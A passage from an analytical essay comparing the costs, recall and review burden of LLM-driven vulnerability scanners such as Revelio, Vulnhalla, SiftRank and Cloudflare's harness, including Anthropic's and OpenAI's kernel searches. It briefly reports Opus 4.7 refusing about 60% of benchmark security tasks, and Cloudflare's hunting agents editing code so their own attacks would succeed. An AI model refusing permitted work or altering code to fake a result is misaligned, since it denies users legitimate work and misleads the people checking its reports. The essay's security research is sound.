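It is also unclear how much of the code Revelio read. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, has 911,000 lines by the paper's count, or about 7.5 million tokens at Heelan's ratio. Revelio's first stage used 5 million input tokens on it, too few to read all the code once, although the stage is supposed to read each file several times. The same stage used 6.4 million input tokens on DNSMasq, a network program with only 25,000 lines. The line counts may include bundled libraries and tests that Revelio skips, or the tool may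 have limited how much it read. Either way, the average of $43 per project is not a reliable estimate of the cost of fully scanning a large codebase.

### What the Revelio benchmark measured

To measure recall, Hou and colleagues used 100 projects from CyberGym, a collection of known vulnerabilities in open-source software. They couldn't afford to scan all the projects in full, so they told each tool which file contained the known bug. The table compares Revelio with three coding agents, including Sorcar, which also comes from Berkeley. The total cost and cost per known bug are calculated from the paper's figures. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 refused about 60% of the time, so Hou and colleagues reran the failed tasks with Opus 4.6.

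| Tool | Known bugs found, of 100 | All confirmed bugs | Bugs claimed | Total cost | Cost per confirmed bug | Cost per known bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio | 69 | 175 | 175 | $1,590 | $9.10 | $23 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 or 4.6 | 53 | 55 | 107 | $890 | $16.20 | $17 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39 | 39 | 97 | $350 | $8.96 | $9 |
| Sorcar, Opus 4.7 | 31 | 31 | 43 | $190 | $6.27 | $6 |

Revelio found the most bugs and would have left a reviewer no false claims to sort through. Hou and colleagues describe the costs as comparable, which is fair per confirmed bug, but Revelio's total cost was nearly twice that of Claude Code and eight times that of Sorcar. Repeated runs of the cheaper agents might have narrowed the gap in bugs found, although the prompt told them to find every memory error and they could have kept searching.

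The result probably doesn't depend on the models having memorised the bugs. On ten vulnerabilities published after the models' release, again with the file supplied, Revelio found nine, Claude Code seven, Codex six and Sorcar two.

Hou and colleagues argue that Revelio would find a known bug in this test if and only if a scan of the whole project would have found it, but their costs suggest otherwise. Scanning one file cost about $16 on average in the benchmark, while scanning an entire project cost $43 in the field search. Revelio must have done far less work per file in the field, and it probably had to choose among candidates from different files for the expensive confirmation stage. The 69% recall was measured at $16 per file, so it doesn't apply to a $43 scan of a whole project. At the benchmark rate, scanning a project with 500 files would cost $8,000.

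They also varied Revelio's settings on ten of the projects. By default, Revelio passes the top five candidates to the confirmation stage and allows five attempts at each.

| Setting | Known bugs found, of 10 | All confirmed bugs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: top five, five attempts, Haiku then Sonnet | 9 | 17 | $109 |
| Top candidate only | 6 | 6 | $72 |
| Top ten candidates | 8 | 16 | $211 |
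| One attempt per candidate | 6 | 10 | $102 |
| Ten attempts per candidate | 9 | 13 | $143 |
| Haiku for both stages | 3 | 3 | $56 |
| Sonnet for both stages | 8 | 14 | $118 |

Passing ten candidates on for testing instead of five nearly doubled the cost and found one fewer bug. The extra candidates can't have made the tool worse at testing the first five, so the drop is presumably chance. Ten projects are too few to show that five is the best number. But the share of candidates that Sonnet confirmed fell from 53% to 41%, which suggests that the ranking put the better candidates first.

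The last two rows are more relevant to Fort's argument. Using Haiku instead of Sonnet for the first read saved about $9 and lost no bugs. Using Haiku for confirmation as well cut the number of confirmed bugs from 17 to 3. A cheap model that reads everything can produce good candidates, but it may not be able to confirm them.

In these tests, confirmation cost about $2 per candidate under the default settings. At that rate, the $216 spent on confirmation across the seven field projects would have covered about 110 candidates. The paper doesn't report how many candidates the first stage produced, but Revelio was set to propose five per source file. Unless the filters removed nearly all of them, many candidates probably never reached Sonnet.

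### GlobaLeaks and the $77 finding

A sanitizer can't detect faulty permission checks in a web application, so people have to judge most of the reports. In *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?*, Ongaro and Fiorillo (2026) describe a large audit of this kind. Their company, ISGroup, spent June 2026 examining GlobaLeaks, an open-source platform for anonymous whistleblowing that security firms had audited repeatedly since 2013.

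The audit used about 12,000 model requests and 1.24 billion tokens, and cost roughly $3,140. GPT-5.5 Pro, set to reason at length, processed 7% of the tokens but accounted for 62% of the cost. The cheaper GPT-5.5 did most of the reading.

The final report contains 29 vulnerabilities and 12 denial-of-service issues, which let someone make the service slow or unavailable. The advertised cost of $77 per finding is $3,140 divided by all 41. Dividing by only the 29 vulnerabilities gives $108. Ongaro and Fiorillo rated 17 of the 41 findings as medium or high severity ($185 each) and only two as high ($1,570 each). Both high-severity flaws concerned control of accounts. In one, a user whom an administrator had disabled could regain access through the password-reset process.

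None of these figures includes people's time. ISGroup first discarded duplicates, generic advice and unsupported candidates. It didn't publish how many, but Ongaro and Fiorillo acknowledge that the real findings came out of "a much larger heap of plausible-looking noise". ISGroup then did a second review of the remaining 110 records with the project's developers. These records were the 41 findings, 42 suggestions for strengthening the software, and 27 candidates that the reviewers decided were not vulnerabilities. If reviewing each record cost $50, the second review alone would cost $5,500, more than the models did.

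The number of findings may also overstate what the models contributed. GlobaLeaks (2026) credits the 29 vulnerabilities and 12 denial-of-service issues to ISGroup's assessment and to many contributions from community members and users. Ongaro and Fiorillo had no comparison group of human auditors with the same time and budget, so they can't separate the models' contribution from that of the people directing them. The models' training data may also have included GlobaLeaks's published audits.

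The audit was exhaustive in a different sense from Fort's. Ongaro and Fiorillo took 40 categories of weakness from a public catalogue and searched the whole repository separately for each, which took about two to seven hours. This ensures that the model considers every category, but the agent still chooses which files to open. Codex, which ISGroup used, often missed bugs in Li and colleagues' tests because it hadn't looked in the right place.

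### An agent run for every file

*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Carlini searched the Linux kernel file by file, using a prompt that told Claude Code it was taking part in a security competition and asked it to write up the most serious vulnerability it found. Asking for only one vulnerability limits the number of reports, but a second bug in the same file may go unreported.

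Thomas Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes another step, in which Carlini gives each report to a new run of Claude Code and asks it to verify that the bug is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of this process at "almost 100%" but doesn't say how many reports that covers or who judged the results. Carlini was more cautious about the several hundred kernel crashes he hadn't yet checked, and didn't want to send the maintainers "potential slop". Lynch's search found five Linux vulnerabilities that Carlini had fixed or reported.

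Lynch doesn't give the cost of the search, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose the kernel has 60,000 source files and each run uses 100,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. At the prices Fort lists for Claude Opus 4.6, the model Carlini used, each run would cost about 63 cents and scanning the whole kernel about $37,500. The verification runs would add to this total.

The number of tokens per run is the weakest assumption. The total would be about $22,000 at 37 cents per run, the median that Korda and Evron used to estimate the cost of an unfiltered scan, and $1.8 million at Vidoc Security's upper limit of $30 per file. Discounts for repeated input could lower the bill, while long sessions could raise it a lot.

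Selection can therefore still save a lot of money when each file gets its own agent run. Scanning only the top 10% of files would cut the middle estimate from $37,500 to $3,750, plus the cost of ranking. The same selection would have saved Fort less than $90. His claim that reading everything is affordable holds for a single-pass scan with a small model, but an agent run on every file of a kernel is a serious expense for most open-source projects.

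Carlini's results also suggest that coverage can't make up for a weaker model. When he tried to reproduce his findings with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then six to eight months old, they found only a small fraction of the bugs. Fort is more optimistic about small models, but he too expects his scanner to miss many of the more complex logical bugs that AISLE has found.

### Bugs that a ranking might have missed

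The strongest evidence for scanning every file would be a serious bug in a file that a reasonable ranking had put near the bottom. The FreeBSD scan didn't clearly find such a bug. All three bugs that Fort describes were in code that handles network traffic or logins, which Anthropic's ranking for Mythos would probably have put near the top. Three of the five Linux bugs on Lynch's list were in the kernel's file-sharing code, which would probably also have ranked near the top.

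One of the other two Linux bugs is a better candidate. It was in kernel code that displays diagnostic information about pending input and output, and a model scoring files by name or purpose could easily have given that code a low score.

GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform, offers a more convincing case. When a user grants someone access to a report, the confirmation screen identifies recipients only by a display name, which any recipient can change. A user could therefore give access to the wrong person, which could reveal a source's identity. Ongaro and Fiorillo rated this as medium severity and found the same weakness on two other screens. The code that lays out a confirmation screen doesn't parse raw data or check passwords, so a ranking based on exposure to attackers would probably have placed it low despite that risk.

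Researchers could directly test whether a ranking would have lost the confirmed bugs by taking the versions of these projects from before the repairs, ranking every file, and seeing where the bugs fall. Even at one cent per file, ranking the FreeBSD kernel would cost only $350. The test would still miss any bugs that the original scans had overlooked.

### Bugs that span several files

A scan that reads every file can still miss bugs that depend on more than one file. In Revelio's first stage, the model looks for candidates in the file it is reading and sees little of the project beyond the test program. If the code in that file looks safe on its own, no candidate reaches the confirmation stage, where Sonnet could have explored the rest of the repository. Fort's scanner can search other files for text but has no agent to follow a chain of evidence across files.

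Carlini's agents can open other files, so a search that starts from each file has two chances to find a bug that depends on two files. The 23-year-old Linux bug similarly depended on two pieces of code. In 2003, a developer sized a buffer to fit the largest reply it then had to hold. The kernel later used the same buffer for another kind of reply, which could be much longer. A model might miss the bug if it read only the code that set the buffer's size or only the later code.

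It is unknown how many bugs of this kind the scans missed, because none of the teams had a list of those present. But Ongaro and Fiorillo did change their method because of the problem. They first asked models to examine one component at a time, which mostly produced findings confined to that component. They then had models search the whole repository for one category of weakness at a time, which led the models to connect code in different files. The second method also used a stronger model and ran for hours instead of minutes, which may explain part of the improvement.

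## Field searches that ranked or filtered the code first

Carlini's Linux search ran an agent on every file. For Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had the model score files from 1 to 5, and agents worked through them from the highest score down. A final Mythos agent then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting. Requiring bugs to be interesting removes real ones that would affect hardly anybody, before outside contractors spend time on them.

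About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or at most about $20 per run on average. They produced the 27-year-old networking bug and several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 40, the average cost per finding was at most about $500. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to handle video and images, cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

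The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody could have known which of the thousand runs would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds a bug like that and each run costs $20, finding one requires a budget of about $20,000. Paying only $50 would require knowing in advance which file to start from and that a single run on it would be enough.

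A good ranking lowers the price from the first figure towards the second. If the bug was in the first tenth of the list, an auditor who stopped there would have paid about $2,000 to find it but missed whatever the other 900 runs found. It is unknown whether Anthropic's ranking was that good, because Carlini and colleagues don't report how many files got each score, how far down the list the agents went, or how many findings came from files with each score.

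Anthropic's internal benchmark could be a better test because it runs the model once on every entry point, without ranking them. Across roughly 7,000 entry points, Mythos produced 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels and reached the highest level on ten targets. A model could score the same entry points without seeing these results, and Anthropic could then check whether the crashes were concentrated in the high-scoring ones.

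OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a far more expensive search of the Linux kernel in November 2026. Its discovery stage uses scout agents and analyst agents, names that suggest a first look followed by closer study. One run cost $1.2 million, validated 948 vulnerabilities that let a local user gain extra privileges, and generated patches for them. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability, each with a working exploit. The total is about 32 times the rough estimate of $37,500 for a Carlini-style run on every kernel file, although it also covers exploits and patches. At these prices, even a crude first stage that steers agents away from hopeless code could easily save more than it costs.

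### Forty summaries instead of 8,500 files

A May 2026 experiment on Umbraco, an open-source system for managing websites, was much more selective. It reduced 8,500 files to about 40 summaries and cost under $20, compared with an estimated $4,000 for analysing everything. Of the 20 candidates it produced, four were worth fixing and none became a CVE.

That is at most $5 in model costs for each bug worth fixing. Reviewing the 20 candidates at $50 each would cost another $1,000, so review would still account for nearly all the expense.

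The $4,000 is an estimate. Nobody ran the full scan, so it is unknown whether spending the other $3,980 would have found a serious vulnerability. The estimate works out at 47 cents per file, close to the price of an agent run. Fort read the 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel for under $100, and at that rate a single-pass scan of 8,500 files would cost less than $25. The experiment saved a lot of money compared with running an agent on every file, but hardly any compared with a single-pass scan.

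### Static analysis first, a model second

The security company CyberArk used static analysis to select targets. Kosman argued in *Flaw And Order*, a talk at Black Hat Europe 2025, that a model searching freely has to guess both where a flaw is and what kind it is, and that more options lead to more invented flaws. A CodeQL alert gives both the line of code and the type of mistake. But CodeQL raised 90,288 alerts in four projects (curl, Redis, the Linux kernel and FFmpeg). Reviewing them at three minutes each would take one person about two years.

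Kosman's tool, Vulnhalla, gives each alert to a model along with the surrounding code. The model can request more code, such as a called function or the definition of a constant, which the tool looks up in tables built from CodeQL's database. Before giving a verdict, the model has to answer set questions about the data involved. For a copy between two buffers, these include where the program declares each buffer, how big it is and what checks apply to it. The model needs these answers because the alert shows only that the copy uses the source's size as its limit, and whether that is dangerous depends on how big the source can get.

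Kosman reports results for four CodeQL rules. Three of them concern scanf, a C function that reads formatted input.

| CodeQL rule | Alerts | Kept by the model | Real issues | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of scanf not checked | 549 | 162 | 101 | 1 |
| Result of scanf checked incorrectly | 52 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy limited by the source's size | 189 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| scanf reads text with no length limit | 84 | 42 | 35 | 3 |
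| Total | 874 | 239 | 139 | 7 |

The talk lists eight CVEs in all, including one in the Linux kernel and one in FFmpeg. Kosman (2025), in *Vulnhalla*, reports that the whole effort took two days of work and cost under $80, or at most $10 per CVE, excluding labor.

About 58% of the alerts the model kept were real issues, but only 3% led to a CVE. An unchecked scanf is often a real mistake with no security consequences.

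The drop from 549 alerts to 162 is a 70% reduction in all alerts, though Kosman describes it as a reduction in false positives. If every real issue survived the filter, false alarms fell from 448 to 61, or by 86%, so the filter may be better than described. It could also be worse if it removed real bugs, and the talk does not include a count of those among the 635 alerts that the model rejected.

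fearyj, a developer, measured that kind of loss in a small test of similar filters on 250 C files. CodeQL alone reported 39 of the 150 bugs and raised 55 false alarms. The strictest model removed 52 of the false alarms but also 14 of the 39 real bugs. A more lenient one removed 30 false alarms and lost four bugs. Even the strict filter lost far fewer bugs than CodeQL, which had already missed 111.

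CyberArk also did much of its selecting through its choice of rules. If the whole $80 went on those 874 alerts, each cost about nine cents, and checking all 90,288 alerts would cost around $8,300. At the same rate of rejection, about 24,700 would remain for people to review. Using only four rules avoids this workload but misses every other kind of mistake. For example, none of the four covers the FFmpeg bug that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail, in which a counter grows too large for the table that stores it.

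### Suggesting a flaw before looking for it

GitHub Security Lab has a model produce the alerts by suggesting likely flaws, which a separate task then audits. The model sometimes began auditing while still making suggestions, so GitHub had to tell it not to. The audit task starts afresh, and in its instructions GitHub warns that the suggestions are only speculation and requires a realistic attack with the file and line for every step.

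Across 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users, the model suggested 1,003 issues. The audits marked 139 of them as vulnerabilities, and 91 remained after removing duplicates. GitHub's staff checked all 91 by hand, rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor, and kept 19 that were serious enough to report. They read nearly five reports for each one worth sending, which would cost about $240 at $50 per report.

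Unimportant bugs wasted more of the reviewers' time than false positives, despite prompts to leave out low-severity issues. GitHub later added another model stage that removed roughly half of the low-severity reports but also downgraded a couple of borderline vulnerabilities that GitHub had considered worth reporting. If "a couple" means two, reviewers would read 63 reports to find 17 vulnerabilities, or 3.7 reports per vulnerability instead of 4.8.

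The suggestions seem fairly generic. For each of the eight most commonly suggested types of flaw, between 12% and 18% of suggestions passed the audit. Six other types, including SQL injection and memory errors, accounted for 57 suggestions and no vulnerabilities. Dropping those six types would have avoided about 6% of the audits without losing any vulnerabilities in this sample. Business logic flaws had the highest pass rate, at 6 of 24.

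A flaw that the model never suggests for a component doesn't get its own audit, and GitHub hasn't measured how many flaws it misses this way. Only three of the 1,003 suggestions concerned memory safety. Most of the projects use languages that prevent such errors, but GitHub suspects that its method is also weak at finding them.

### Ranking by repeated comparison

Anthropic's five-point scale must produce ties. In a project with 5,000 files, at least 1,000 will share a score, with nothing in the scale to determine which to read first. Scores also tend to inflate. As an example, Gross cites published vulnerabilities, more than 200 of which had the maximum severity score of 10 by October 2025. A model that sees one function at a time can't compare it with others, and much of a program can look dangerous in isolation.

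Gross (2025), in *Sift or Get Off the PoC*, reports that his first attempt scored functions separately and gave inconsistent numbers. Comparing every function with every other would avoid this, but 2,197 functions make about 2.4 million pairs. His method, SiftRank, compares small groups instead:

1. Shuffle the items and divide them into batches of, say, ten.
2. Have the model put each batch in order, so that every item gets a position from 1 to 10.
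3. Shuffle again, repeat, and average each item's positions. After t rounds, its score is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ)/t, where lower is better.
4. Look for the bend in the sorted scores that separates a few strong items from the rest. Once the bend stays in the same place for several rounds, set aside everything below it and start again with the items above it.

A function grouped with nine dangerous ones may rank last in that batch, but repeated shuffling evens out the effect of any single grouping. With batches of ten and a limit of 50 rounds, the first pass takes at most five model calls per item, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to the size of the list.

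The paper reports one test on a security problem. SonicWall had repaired a login flaw in its firewall software, and the update changed 2,197 functions. The public advisory said only that the flaw involved authentication and session cookies. Gross had a model summarise each function, then ranked the summaries by how well they matched the advisory, both singly and in pairs where one function calls the other. The pair containing the vulnerable function ranked fourth out of 2,713 items. A further step grouped neighbouring functions, and the group of five containing the vulnerable one ranked first. The ranking took 99 seconds and cost $0.82, or $1.47 with the summaries. The total comes to about $0.0007 per function, a third of the selection cost assumed in the invented example.

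This test is much easier than looking for an unknown bug, because the advisory described the flaw and one of the changed functions had to contain the repair. Gross says he has also found unknown flaws in widely used commercial products by asking which function most likely contains an authentication bypass, but he gives no figures. He judged his rankings of 3,000 kernel subsystems and 2,700 popular repositories by whether the top entries looked right to him.

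A relative ranking also puts something first even if none of the code is vulnerable. An auditor can use it to choose where to start but not to decide when to stop, because the stopping rule requires an estimate of each unit's chance of containing a bug.

*Needles at Scale* (Bommarito, 2026) labelled functions without comparing them, on a much larger scale, covering the 7.2 million functions in a complete installation of Windows. A cheap model labelled each function's risk and who could reach it. The model saw the function's name, the functions it calls and a few measurements, such as its distance from the nearest entry point, but never the code. It rated only 0.18% of functions critical, so the scores didn't inflate as Gross's argument would predict. The instruction to reason from the measurements may have helped. Even so, the model attributed specific memory errors to some of the critical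 functions, although nothing in the measurements supported this.

About 22,000 functions, or 0.3% of the total, had a high or critical risk, could be reached by an outsider or another program, and called certain memory-handling functions. Bommarito considers this few enough for a person or an agent to work through. At the rates in the Antaeus evaluation, having a model read these functions one at a time would cost about $140 but produce roughly 7,200 unmatched reports. Reviewing those at $50 each would cost $360,000, so the shortlist is short enough for a model but too long for a person. Bommarito leaves open whether it contains more bugs than a random list of the same length.

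### Measuring what a ranking keeps

De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, did test their selection on known bugs. They searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects. Simple rules first picked out functions with a suspicious pattern, such as a fixed-size buffer filled with data whose length comes from the input. Other rules used each project's history to find fixes that developers had made in one place but not in similar code elsewhere. A small model, Intern-Decision-4B, then scored the chosen functions. It only scores each permitted answer to a fixed question, without generating text, so it can run on a gaming PC at about ten decisions per second.

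Stronger agents and people reviewed the lists from the top. They confirmed 187 memory errors, each reproduced with a sanitizer.

For the test, De Wachter and colleagues randomly drew 75 published vulnerabilities from projects where they hadn't found anything, and ran the selection on the code as it was before each fix.

| Stage | Vulnerabilities remaining, of 75 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
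| Function present in the prepared code | 72 | 3 |
| Flagged by a rule | 29 | 43 |
| Within the limit on functions per project | 18 | 11 |
| In the project's top 25 | 16 | 2 |

A reviewer who read the top 25 functions in each project would see 16 of the 75 vulnerabilities, or 21%. The invented example assumed 70%, and Antaeus kept all 35 of its known bugs, though it searched for only two kinds of flaw. The rules and the limit per project excluded 54 vulnerabilities that a better model could not have recovered, while the ranking lost only two.

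The ranking didn't add much either. Random order would have put about 11 of the 18 remaining vulnerabilities in the top 25, because the lists were short. The model placed nine in the top ten and random order would have placed seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model also did badly when De Wachter and colleagues used its scores to discard code rather than rank it. A cut-off at 0.5 rejected all three real leads in one test. Chaining several model judgements was worse than asking one question, and the best two-stage chain kept only three of eight known bugs. A simple check for unsafe memory operations, followed by a single question about untrusted input, kept all eight and removed 56% of the false alarms. The researchers chose that design after seeing its results on those eight bugs, so its perfect score is optimistic.

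Part of the reason is that the score mostly reflects what kind of code a function is. Given a vulnerable function and an unrelated safe one, the model scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time. When it scored 71 functions before and after their repair, the vulnerable version scored higher in only 30 cases and the repaired one in 25, with 16 ties. One repair changed a single word of code and lowered the score from 0.307 to 0.294. Recognising risky code is useful for choosing what to read, but it can't show whether a bug is there.

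De Wachter and colleagues didn't record what the agents and reviewers cost. They acknowledge that their study doesn't test whether cheap selection lowers the total cost of finding a vulnerability.

### How selection loses bugs

A selection stage checks only for signs of danger that someone has thought of, so it tends to miss bugs in code that looks unremarkable. The GlobaLeaks confirmation screen and the libvirt function that sets a timeout are examples. Bommarito's filter would drop many functions like these because it requires a call that handles memory. Access-control flaws rarely need such a call, yet they were the most common kind that GitHub's audits flagged, accounting for 38 of the 139. The rules in *Look Here, Then Decide* were also uneven, flagging 18 of 41 bugs that write outside a buffer but only 2 of 8 uses of released memory.

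Bommarito left 1.7 million Windows functions, 23% of the total, out of the ranking because Microsoft publishes no names for them. That may be reasonable, since the model had so little other information to use, but a missing name isn't evidence for or against a function's safety.

Most selection stages judge one unit at a time, so they are also weak on bugs that involve several components. Gross's pairs of functions help when one function calls the other, but they would not help with a bug like Heelan's second one in ksmbd, which needs no such call. Real flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, usually involve several functions. When De Wachter and colleagues tried their method on smart contracts, all 61 leads were false.

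Such losses are less likely when an agent can open other files. GitHub found a flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that involved two files. A function in one checks passwords, but a function in the other doesn't wait for the result and so accepts any password. An agent given either file could have found the flaw by opening the other.

Rankings also tend to favour the same famous targets. The Linux kernel topped Gross's list of repositories, Redis and Chromium also ranked highly, and many other people search these projects too. De Wachter and colleagues found that 20% of the highly ranked leads survived a first review in projects that mostly had no regular fuzzing, compared with 4% to 12% in the most widely used projects. Their search produced no leads in OpenSSL, where AISLE had found 15 vulnerabilities. An estimate of the chance that a unit contains a bug should therefore account for how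 thoroughly others have already searched it, which a ranking by apparent danger leaves out.

Blind spots are likely to overlap when the same model ranks the code and searches it, as in Anthropic's search. If the model doesn't recognise some kind of danger, it will rank that code low, but it would probably also miss the bug if it read the code. The ranking therefore causes the auditor to miss few additional bugs, but the overlap can distort a test of how well the ranking works. An auditor who scans a sample of low-ranked files with the same model will find few bugs, and may wrongly conclude that the files contain few.

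Reviewers can introduce a similar bias by following the ranking. De Wachter and colleagues examined 51 lists from their own search that each contained at least one confirmed bug. The top ten entries of these lists included 24 confirmed bugs in total, 7.5 times as many as expected from random order. But the reviewers had read the lists from the top, so bugs further down had less chance of being confirmed. The candidates they rejected ranked even higher on average than the confirmed bugs, which shows that they had concentrated on the top of the lists. De Wachter and colleagues therefore treat 7.5 as an upper bound. On the 75 published vulnerabilities, which other people had found, the ranking did only 1.3 to 1.4 times as well as random order, although those lists were also shorter, which left less room to improve on random order.

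## Commercial scanners and company-wide deployments

A company that scans its own code can ask the developers who wrote it whether a reported vulnerability is real. That should make its figures more informative than those from the field searches, but few companies publish what their developers decided. Most companies that publish anything also sell security products, and their conclusions tend to favour those products.

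### Cloudflare's tasks by area and attack class

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) is the most detailed account of a company-wide search. It describes a system that has scanned 128 repositories in languages including C, Rust and Python. Cloudflare doesn't sell the system, but it sells security services, so it benefits from looking well defended.

Three agents first read a repository and describe its architecture and the threats it faces. The system then creates tasks, each pairing an area of code with an attack class. About ten attack classes are built in, and the first agents can add others that suit the repository. A hunting agent works on each task and can compile pieces of the code and try to crash them. If it notices something suspicious outside its task, it can start another agent there. Tasks started this way make up about 9% of the total. A later stage, Gapfill,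 creates more tasks for combinations of area and attack class that still seem thinly covered.

This is close to an exhaustive scan, because it doesn't use a ranking to discard code before the search. But each agent chooses which files to open, and an area the first agents overlook may never get a task.

Hunting takes almost all the computing budget, and each Gapfill pass uses about half as much computing as the first hunt. A hunt followed by three Gapfill passes therefore uses 2.5 times as much computing as one hunt, compared with four times for four full hunts. Repeated passes matter because a single run of Cloudflare's earlier, simpler tool found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and mostly the simpler ones. Cloudflare doesn't report how many bugs each Gapfill pass adds, so a pass may also find fewer bugs than a full hunt.

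Cloudflare caps the number of tasks per repository, which leaves more money for the repositories where agents are finding bugs. This is also a form of selection, but it uses the results of the scan instead of a prediction. However, when a hunting agent finds nothing, the system labels the run "shallow" and repeats it, whereas under search theory a failed search should lower a place's priority. Repeating the run makes sense if many empty runs are really crashes, and Cloudflare has found that suspiciously fast ones are. But it also means paying twice to scan clean code and giving the model a second chance to report a false bug there.

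Cloudflare gave the hunting agents access to Semgrep's static analyser, but in a month they never called it. They read the code and ran it instead. This is weak evidence against using static analysis to select targets, because the agents could call the analyser only after they had been given their tasks.

The system tells its hunting agents to report too much, then filters the results:

| Stage | Findings |
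|---|---|
| Raw candidates | 20,799 |
| Left after validation | 12,057 |
| Total after adding another scanner's findings | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as low-risk or in the wrong repository | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

Validation begins with ordinary code that checks whether the files cited in a report exist. An agent that can't file reports of its own then tries to disprove the finding. Each confirmed finding also needs a test that demonstrates the bug in the original code, because hunting agents sometimes edited the code to make their own attack work. A different model later removes duplicates and judges whether each bug matters in production.

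At $50 per report, reading all the raw candidates would cost about $1.04 million, compared with $362,000 for the 7,245 that reached the teams. Duplicates made up 39% of the combined pool of 13,841 from 145 repositories, so a cost model that excludes them can have a large gap.

Models and tests made all these decisions. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the 7,245 findings its engineers accepted, or what the search cost in dollars. It says the system ends up with 80 bugs in a typical repository of 30,000 lines, about ten of them urgent. That is one bug for every 375 lines, so the total probably includes many minor ones.

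### What it costs to read the reports

In *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, Contrast Security tested a much simpler scan on a 1.8-million-line business application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumes each finding takes 30 minutes to review, for a total of 1,780 hours, or most of a working year. At Contrast's rate of $72 an hour, the review would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

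Contrast promotes a rival approach, monitoring applications as they run to see which code real traffic reaches, so it has an interest in making source-code scanning look expensive. Its total is also based on someone reading every finding. Reading only the 1,000 findings that the model rated high-severity would take 500 hours and cost $36,000.

Contrast describes the vast majority of the findings as noise but doesn't say how many were real. It details two that were reported as critical SQL injections, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. One query already handled its input safely, and the other used only a fixed value from the program. The application had been through years of security testing, so most of the easy bugs were probably gone, and a newer application might have yielded more real findings.

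Contrast also tried to filter reports automatically. Claude reviewed 523 findings it had produced, confirming 1.1% and leaving 73% undecided. A panel of three models from different developers confirmed 14.9% and left 57% undecided. After the panel's review, people would still have had to read about 376 of the findings, and Contrast's engineers judged half of those that got through the panel to be false.

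This is far worse than the hypothetical $1 check or the best method in the Tencent study, which covered only three kinds of bug. Evidently, a general model reviewing every kind of report can't be relied on to do as well.

Contrast Security got better findings from a set of specialised agents, one for each class of vulnerability. It didn't finish that scan on the large application but estimated that it would cost $43,000 to $107,000. The same agents scanned a 50,000-line application for $50, and at that rate 1.8 million lines would cost only $1,800. Contrast argues that costs grow faster than the amount of code. Costs in the simple scan did grow faster, but only by a factor of about three, while the estimate for the specialised agents implies a factor of at least 24.

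An older test measures precision more clearly because people checked every report. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini searched 11 open-source Python applications, totaling more than 800,000 lines, for one class of bug at a time. The table shows how many of their reports Semgrep's researchers found to be real.

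| Bug class | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a login or permission check | 6 of 58 (10%) | 5 of 37 (14%) |
| Opening another user's records by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 (22%) | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 (14%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 (5%) | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server send requests for an attacker | 8 of 65 (12%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Putting an attacker's script into a web page | 12 of 74 (16%) | 0 of 28 |
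| All classes | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Claude Code did worst on SQL injection, where it had to follow data through several functions. Semgrep, which sells a static analyser that does this kind of tracing, concludes that agents should work alongside such tools. Precision also varied by application. All ten of Claude Code's reports about access to other users' records were real in one application, and none of seven were in another.

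The Claude Code runs cost $114, or about $2.50 per real vulnerability. Reviewing all 330 reports at $50 each raises the cost per real vulnerability to $361. Even the SQL injection reports, of which 5% were real, are well above the invented example's 1% threshold for being worth reading. These agents are now old, and in the later tests by Li and colleagues, about 80% of Codex's warnings were probably real.

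Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a trial of a much stronger model, in which eleven experts spent more than 500 hours and 40 billion tokens in one month. Tenable, which sells software for managing security weaknesses, concludes that a model like Mythos should supplement conventional tools. It calls the output noisy and says only a fraction of the findings were real exposures, but doesn't give the number of findings or the fraction.

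Tenable estimates that running the model continuously could cost $500,000 per employee per year. The estimate is based on one analyst who used more than 10 billion tokens in the month, about a quarter of the team's total, at a cost of $41,700. If the others paid the same rate per token, the average for the eleven experts was about $15,000 a month, or $182,000 a year. Both annual figures cover writing exploits and analysing compiled programs as well as scanning code.

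The analyst's bill works out to about $4 per million tokens. According to Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Mythos Preview's list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so most of the tokens were presumably repeated input billed at a discount.

Tenable also limited where the language model looked, using a threat model (a description of likely attackers and what they might try) to narrow the search to particular kinds of abuse in particular parts of the code. The language model then attacked a running copy of the program to confirm or reject each suspicion. Tenable didn't compare this with an unrestricted search, so the trial can't show how much the narrowing saved or missed.

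### Scans that disagree with each other

Tenable gave Mythos the same prompt repeatedly and saw the number of findings and their severity vary by as much as 30%. In one application Semgrep tested, three identical runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings.

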